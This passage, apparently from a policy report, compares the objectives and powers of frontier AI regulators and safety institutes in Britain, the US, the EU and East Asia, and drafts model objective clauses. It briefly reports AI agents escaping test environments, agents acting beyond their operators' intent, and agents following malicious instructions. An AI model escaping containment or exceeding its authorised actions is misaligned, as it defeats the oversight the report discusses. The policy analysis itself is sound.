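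Parliament's oversight is also fairly weak. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the institute was one of several organisations whose AI agents took actions over the summer that their operators had not intended. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated itself and published its findings.

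### An American centre inside a competitiveness agency

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate anyone. A 1988 trade law gave NIST its current name and the aim of making American industry more competitive. NIST's mission statement still begins with promoting innovation and "industrial competitiveness".

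A standards agency has less reason than a safety regulator to treat this as a conflict. NIST helps industry by measuring things accurately, and a flattering measurement of a faulty product does not help its buyers. The conflict is sharper when the centre decides what to publish. A report that an American model is easy to misuse could protect the public but also help a foreign competitor, and NIST's mission does not specify which matters more.

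CAISI has no founding Act. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or redefine the centre, but it would not necessarily make the centre independent, as the NRC's recent history shows.

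### What the 2025 renamings changed

Both governments renamed their institutes in the first half of 2025. In February, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better described what the team had always done and that its work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse.

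The change was bigger than he suggested. The 2023 paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's likely early priorities, but they no longer appear among the examples of research on the AI Security Institute's website. Those examples still include whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control them and how they might influence people's views. The institute's publications since the renaming include a report on trends in frontier AI and a study of AI persuasion in the journal Science. The renaming seems to have ended the planned work on bias and discrimination but left the research on loss of control largely intact.

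The US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, CIO Dive reported. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that he told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

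Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed it as the same core mission under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

The centre's published work gives each of them some support. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The renamed centre's best-known early report, published in September 2025, was about the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The report was useful, and it closely matched Lutnick's instruction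 to study adversaries' systems.

The centre was still testing American products. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. MacKenzie was therefore broadly right about what the staff were doing, but Carvao had a point about public accountability, because the public learned of the flaws from OpenAI.

By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, says officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had also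 kept its voluntary framework for testing frontier models hidden from the public.

The 2025 renaming is unlikely to explain this silence on its own, since the centre published the DeepSeek report after being renamed. The British institute also received a narrower, more security-focused remit in 2025, and it continued to publish. The centre's lack of a leader and the White House's involvement are more immediate explanations.

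### Europe's four aims

Article 1 gives the EU's AI Act several purposes. The Act is meant to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation.

Article 1 of the AI Act puts the internal market first because the EU can pass only laws that its treaties allow, and it based most of the Act on its power to harmonise national rules for trade. The order is therefore a poor guide to priority. The verbs are a little more informative, because "ensuring" a high level of protection is more demanding than "supporting" innovation. EU judges often interpret a law in light of its purposes, so Article 1 could affect the outcome of a close case, though a company and a regulator could each cite it in its favour.

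The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, six months before the Act came into force. The office is part of the Commission's technology directorate and has units for regulation and safety as well as innovation. The FAA has a similar combination of tasks.

The AI Office's powers matter most for the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

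- demand documents and information
- test a model, or appoint experts to do so
- require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

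The Commission's first known steps concern AI agents that escaped from test environments. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

The outcome may depend on the Act's scope. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission's large fines will be of little use against one of the risks that most worry the British institute, because Article 1's aim of a high level of protection cannot give the Commission authority over activities that Article 2 exempts.

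### Korea and Japan put development in the title

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its full title refers to both AI development and trust, and its purposes include protecting people's rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness. The Act lets the science minister run an AI safety institute, which the government had already opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. The institute's first director described it as a partner to Korean companies, not a regulator.

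Korea's science ministry enforces the Act. It can investigate companies and order them to correct breaches, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The purpose clauses of the Korean and EU laws both combine protection with support for industry. But a large developer could face a fine tens of thousands of times bigger in Europe than in Korea, and that difference is likely to affect its behaviour more than any difference between the two clauses.

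Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes AI more openly. Its purpose is to advance the development and use of AI in order to improve people's lives and the economy, and one of its principles is international competitiveness. The government can study cases where AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law has no penalties.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, before the law was passed, inside an IT agency that the economy ministry oversees. The same ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power before Fukushima. That precedent gives little reason for concern yet, because the institute develops evaluation methods and does not approve AI systems. It would be more relevant if Japan gave the institute the power to stop a release.

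### California and New York regulate through existing bodies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, did not create a regulator. It opens with findings that praise the state's AI industry and warn of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The findings may help a judge interpret the law, but they set no objective for any official.

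Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue them. Neither body has a duty to help AI companies grow, though the law also includes plans for a public computing cluster to support research. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

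New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. So New York can punish a company for failing to disclose a danger, but the Act gives the state no general power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

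When she signed the Act in December 2025, Hochul announced that its new oversight office would be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Section 201 of New York's Financial Services Law directs the department's head to "foster the growth of the financial industry in New York" through "judicious regulation and vigilant supervision". It then lists other aims, such as keeping firms solvent and eliminating fraud, without ranking them.

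The AI office will belong to a department whose growth objective is only for finance, so an AI developer could not easily cite that objective to demand lenient treatment. Banks might have a better argument if strict oversight of AI made their services more expensive, though the department could answer that it also has to keep banks sound. The department's habits may matter more than the objective. It has long examined powerful companies and fined them heavily, whereas California's emergency office mainly prepares for fires and earthquakes.

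Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What the federal proposals would let the government do

Members of Congress have proposed several federal frameworks, and the arguments about them are mostly about who sets the standards and whether states can go further. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would write existing programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. In the Senate, the Democrat Maria Cantwell has written a frontier AI framework. Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced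 the "patchwork" of state rules.

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other safety groups asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to add stricter rules. They did not ask for a particular statement of purpose. That is probably sensible, because companies could comply with a well-worded objective on paper if they still wrote the standards themselves.

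The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme with an almost purely protective purpose. The Energy Department would test advanced AI systems and collect evidence on risks such as loss of control. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would have no duty to promote AI, but the department already uses AI to speed up research and promotes nuclear power.

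Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

The draft's burden of proof would affect decisions more than its statement of purpose would. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must satisfy the NRC that the public will be adequately protected, so it gets no licence if the evidence is poor. Under Anthropic's draft, poor evidence would favour release, because the government would have to prove the danger. If the British institute is right that nobody can yet show whether safety methods will work on more powerful systems, the two approaches would often lead to opposite decisions about the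 same model. There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's approach, since a regulator that demanded proof of safety might block nearly every new model, including harmless ones.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves the least room for a regulator to balance aims. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. The ban is a detailed rule, but officials would still have discretion over which systems counted as precursors. Reason's critical article argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, which shows how much the bill's reach would depend on those definitions.

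None of these proposals has become law, and bills still pending in January 2027 will lapse.

### Britain promises guardrails but resists compulsory checks

Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still has no such law. When an MP pressed the government on this in May 2026, a minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

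Pressure grew after the summer's incidents. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more open to other measures. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) called the public's safety and security the government's "overriding priority". This wording resembles a primary objective but does not bind any regulator.

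In his October speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The AI Security Institute has the opposite problem, because it has over a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce.

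The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made much the same criticism in November. It listed ten gaps, including no definition of acceptable risk and no legal power to see models before release or to stop a release. It also suggested a statutory duty to prevent harm, which would apply directly to developers rather than to a regulator.

On 30 November Burnham proposed four international guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

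Within a week, Burnham's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent checks before release as "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. Reynolds argued that Britain depends on American models and should not make them harder to obtain. His position is compatible with Burnham's if the experts check only companies that agree to be checked, as the institute does now.

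The government is considering a narrower change, which is to use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to address the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A reporting duty would require companies to give officials information they now share voluntarily, but it would not let officials stop a release.

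## Drafting the objectives of a frontier AI regulator

None of the existing AI mandates ranks safety against innovation, so whoever drafts the next one will have to decide how to combine the two objectives. The older regulators offer some guidance on this and several related decisions.

### How many aims, and in what order

Governments tend to give regulators many objectives. Kirakul, Yong and Zamil surveyed banking authorities in 27 jurisdictions and found that some had as many as 13 objectives besides keeping banks safe and sound. About half of the authorities acknowledged that their objectives could conflict, but only nine ranked them. Kirakul and colleagues recommend giving safety priority, in law or by other means, because this helps supervisors stay independent.

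A single aim would be simpler still. Ofgem's staff relied on their principal objective far more than on the rest of their long list, and a regulator with one aim has no competing aims to rank. But it also has little reason to care about the harm its delays cause. If it held back a useful model for six months, nobody could count the people who would have benefited. Supporters of nuclear power make a similar complaint about the NRC.

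If a regulator has two aims, the drafter can give safety strict priority, set a safety floor or weight the two aims. Strict priority is less safe than it sounds, because officials will decide on the secondary aim whenever they cannot tell the options apart on safety, as the example of the four licensing options showed. That would happen often with AI, because nobody can reliably distinguish a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster from one with a 2% chance.

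Weights avoid this problem but let a large enough benefit justify almost any danger. A floor sets a minimum level of safety that no benefit can override, and the NRC's standard of adequate protection is the best precedent. It is hard to decide where to set the floor for AI because testers have only a few years' experience of systems that keep changing, while nuclear engineers have decades of operating data. A floor still seems the best choice for the worst risks, provided the regulator can adjust it as testing improves.

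### Rules, releases and fines

The growth objective of the British financial regulators covers general rules but not decisions about individual firms, so a firm under investigation has no right to ask for leniency in the name of growth. Many staff at the Prudential Regulation Authority misunderstood this limit.

The same limit would work less well for frontier AI, because so few companies develop it. A rule for every model above a certain size might affect five companies, and a rule for models that can carry out cyber-attacks by themselves might affect only one. The regulator could then make a large concession to a single company and call it general policy. On the other hand, excluding innovation from release decisions would mean ignoring it where delay does the most harm.

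A reasonable compromise is to apply the secondary aim to rules and release decisions, but not to investigations or fines. The ICO's duty to consider innovation extends to fines. This has not visibly made the ICO lenient, but it gives any company facing a fine another argument against it.

### Promotion, measurement and ministers

In 1974 the United States moved nuclear regulation away from the body that promoted nuclear power, and Japan did the same in 2012. Carrigan objects that such splits separate people who need each other's information. This is a smaller problem for AI, because developers hold most of the information a regulator needs.

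Kingman and Vadera, who want lighter regulation in Britain, also favour a separate body for innovation. They propose a statutory UK Innovation Office that would supervise trials of new products under modified rules in every sector, and oversee changes to the rules when trials succeed. An AI regulator could leave the promotion of innovation to such an office. The law would have to specify which body prevails when the office wants a trial that the regulator considers dangerous.

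Officials tend to prioritise what outsiders can measure, such as the FCA's approval times, so a drafter who sets a deadline should pair it with a measure of safety. The number of reported incidents is a risky measure because it rises when companies report more honestly. A better one might be how often outside researchers find dangerous abilities in a model that the regulator's own review missed.

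Ministers can change a regulator's conduct without changing its objective, as the CMA's history shows. In August 2026 *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A law could let ministers publish general guidance but bar them from giving instructions about a particular model. The case for a stronger ministerial role is that elected politicians have a better claim than officials to decide how much risk a country should take. Published guidance lets them do that openly, though it does not stop them from putting pressure on the regulator in private.

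### Powers to match the duties

Ofgem gained duties on sustainable development without much power to act on them. The main AI bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a similar weakness. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as a successor to their earlier draft. The bill would give most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Within 180 days, this official would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and rules for licensing private organisations to check those plans.

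*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the existing testing centre, and special pay for its technical experts. The new bill authorises no money and gives the office no special hiring powers.

The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law. ARI warns that as training becomes more efficient, models that use less computing power may match today's best. Dangerous models could then fall outside the law, and a statement of purpose would not extend the law to cover them.

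*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give officials both access to companies' information and broad discretion only where no other approach would work, supervision could achieve the aim, and the aim is important enough to outweigh the risk of trusting officials. Preventing an AI catastrophe is clearly important enough. Whether supervision could prevent one depends largely on hiring people who understand the models as well as their developers do.

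### What others have proposed

ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum safety standards for the few largest developers. The law would list five kinds of risk, including cyber-attacks and loss of control, and the regulator could add risks to the list but not remove them. It could change its technical standards as the science improved, but could never reduce the margin of safety. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally. ARI's plan gives the regulator no duty to promote AI.

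An early standard might prove needlessly strict and be very hard to relax. ARI's proposal limits this risk by ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it. ARI's case for outside standards is fairly strong. It argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that in two years, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments.

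ControlAI, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, proposes turning Britain's AI Security Institute into an independent regulator that licenses developers. Its proposal for the United States would also ban abilities such as unauthorised self-replication, and could charge regulated companies for the cost of regulation. ControlAI says American licensing should ensure that models "do not pose risks" to the public or national security. If a court read this literally, no useful model would qualify for a licence. To be workable, a safety-only clause needs to limit the risks it covers with a word such as "serious" or "unacceptable".

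In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the Act's aim as protecting people from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The bill has no objective clause, but its first definition contains a balanced mandate. Under that definition, private checkers would assess whether a developer has reduced its risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

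Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. It passes if it would bring $10 billion in benefits but fails if it would bring only $4 billion. The definition therefore allows more danger from more profitable models, which the NRC's floor does not. The definition also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits, which probably nobody knows more about than they do. Because it applies to assessments of individual companies, it could influence decisions more than a general statement of purpose would.

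In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it does not fix technical standards in law, so the checks can change as models do. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The new bill would still stop states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

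At the international level, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a frontier AI agency with a dual mandate, modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spreads the benefits of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. A promotional objective is easier to defend for an international agency than for a national regulator, because countries can refuse to join, and a share of the benefits gives those without leading AI companies a reason to accept inspections.

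### Three model clauses

The clauses below are deliberately short. Each applies to rules and to decisions about releasing a particular model, but not to fines.

| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Safety only | The regulator must protect the public from serious harm involving frontier models. |
| Safety first, innovation second | The regulator's primary objective is to protect the public from serious harm involving frontier models. Where several decisions would protect the public equally well, it must choose the one that best supports innovation. |
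| Balanced | The regulator must make the decision it considers best for the public overall, taking account of serious harm involving frontier models, the benefits of innovation and the country's position in AI. |

### An uncertain model and a foreign rival

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help someone carry out a serious attack. A foreign company will release a similar model to everyone in two months. The regulator can allow a full release, limit the release to vetted users, or delay that limited release by three months.

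The regulator's best guess is that each month in which anyone can use such a model brings a 0.2% chance of an attack that would not otherwise happen. Limiting the model to vetted users reduces this to 0.05%. An attacker needs only one model, so once the rival's model is available, the chance is 0.2% a month whatever the regulator does. The chance of such an attack within a year is roughly the sum of the monthly chances.

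| Decision | If there were no rival | With the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Vetted users only | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Three-month delay, then vetted users only | 0.45% | 2.0% |

Limiting the release to vetted users would cut the chance of an attack by 1.8 percentage points if there were no rival, but the rival's plans reduce that benefit to 0.3 points.

Under the safety-only clause, the regulator would reject a full release, which is the most dangerous option in both columns. Of the other two options, delay looks safer by only 0.1 points, and an early release to vetted users could help software companies and hospitals fix weaknesses before the rival's model arrives. The early release would be safer if that head start reduced the later risk by more than 5%, but nobody could predict the effect that precisely. A cautious regulator would probably choose the delay,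 because it has no other aim that would count against delaying.

Under the safety-first clause, the regulator would probably choose the release to vetted users. It cannot tell whether that or the delay is safer, so it would choose between them on innovation. A full release would not tie with them on safety, though the developer might argue that it does because the 0.2% estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the true figure were 0.02%, a full release would still be more dangerous than a limited one. A careful drafter would specify that options tie only when the regulator is unsure which is riskier, not when it is unsure only how large a risk is.

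Under the balanced clause, the regulator could allow a full release or only a limited one, depending on how much an attack would cost. Suppose a full release would bring the country $500 million more in benefits than a limited one, partly by winning customers before the rival does. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the extra 0.3 percentage points of risk add an expected loss of $300 million, so the regulator would allow the full release. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $3 billion, so the regulator would limit access. Without the rival, the extra risk would be 1.8 percentage points, and even a $100 billion attack would mean an expected loss of $1.8 billion, so the regulator would not allow a full release.

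Foreign competition, usually treated as an argument about innovation, also affects the safety calculation, because blocking a model at home does not protect anyone from a similar one released abroad. A drafter who wants the regulator to ignore this could refer to harm involving "the developer's model" instead of "frontier models". A good reason to do so is that if regulators in two countries each relax their standards because they expect the other to, both countries end up with models that neither would have approved alone.

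### Where the wording makes no difference

A regulator would reach the same decision under all three clauses if the test results were clear. It would block a model that reliably guided amateurs through making a weapon that could kill millions, and allow one that was no more dangerous than existing models. The choice of clause would also matter little if the regulator could not test the model itself, because the 0.2% estimate would then come from the developer.

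As with Anthropic's draft bill, the burden of proof can matter more than the objective clause. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model only after finding an "imminent" (present or impending) catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, before the rival's release, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. A risk guessed at 0.2% a month would be hard to call imminent, so the full release would probably go ahead whatever the regulator's objective.

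ARI would make emergency orders expire after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of severe harm. But emergency orders are only a last resort in the plan. Developers would have to state in advance when they would stop, and they would have to halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. That would delay the invented model under any of the three clauses.

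OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint's evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. A staff shortage would therefore speed up releases under OpenAI's plan but tend to slow them under ARI's.

### A clause for a testing institute

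For an institute that only tests models, ranking safety against innovation matters less than access to the models, honest answers from developers and the freedom to publish. A suitable clause might read:

> The institute must find out what risks advanced AI models pose and report them to the government and the public. Developers must give it the access it needs to test their models before and after release. Nobody may punish a developer on the basis of what it tells the institute, unless the developer lied. The institute must tell the regulator at once about any serious danger. The director decides what to publish, and may withhold only trade secrets and details that would help someone cause harm.

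The ban on punishment for reporting is modelled on aviation, where airlines report more of their mistakes when they are not fined for it. This protection would be harder to offer under ControlAI's plan for Britain, in which the same body would test models and license their developers. A licensing body could demand the information, but orders are unlikely to get engineers to volunteer their doubts.

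The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish in law a Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year and no power to regulate. Developers could choose whether to let the centre test their models.

The text protects candour very strongly. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information from it, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This goes too far if it stops a regulator from acting on a danger the centre discovers. The model clause bans only punishment, so a regulator could still delay the release.

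The bill is weaker on publication. It says the director "may" publish evaluations, so the director could lawfully publish nothing. The centre would also have to support continued American leadership in AI, which gives its staff a reason to hesitate over a report that embarrasses an American company. A useful provision would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would help officials hear about a danger but would not inform the public.

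### What American courts require

Congress can let an agency make rules only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In FCC v. Consumers' Research, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) confirmed that Congress must make clear both "the general policy" and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The court upheld the scheme at issue, which subsidizes phone and internet services, by six votes to three.

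The nondelegation test is easy to pass. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. All three model clauses state a general policy, but Congress would still need to define frontier models and serious harm, and list the regulator's powers. The balanced clause is the most exposed to challenge because it gives the least guidance. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that courts expect more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the entire national economy, as decisions about frontier AI eventually might.

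The case also matters for the private organisations that would check developers under the FRONTIER Act. The challengers argued that a private company was really running the subsidy scheme. The court disagreed because the FCC made the final decisions, according to SCOTUSblog. An AI law would be safer from a similar challenge if private checkers gave advice and officials imposed any penalty, as ARI proposes.

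The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in Loper Bright also affects how precisely Congress should write. It ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide the best reading themselves. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court cited Loper Bright in the subsidy case when it read the FCC's powers more narrowly than the dissenting judges did. If a law barred models that pose a "serious" risk without defining the word, a judge with no technical training could end up deciding what it means.

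Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The U.S. House of Representatives text, for example, tells the under secretary to set thresholds at the level that official "determines is best calculated" to cover dangerous models. The words "it considers best" in the balanced clause have a similar effect. A regulator would still have to explain its decision, as the SEC learned, but a court would have less reason to replace that decision with its own.

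In a third ruling, Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports, but an AI regulator could hardly count on the same treatment.

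A president who wanted the hypothetical model released could therefore replace a regulator who refused. The replacement would have to apply the same statute, so a firm safety floor would offer more protection than a clause that leaves the balance to the regulator's judgement, but only if someone had the right to challenge an unlawful release in court. Congress may have more room to protect the director of a testing institute from removal, since a body that only studies models and publishes results arguably exercises no executive power.
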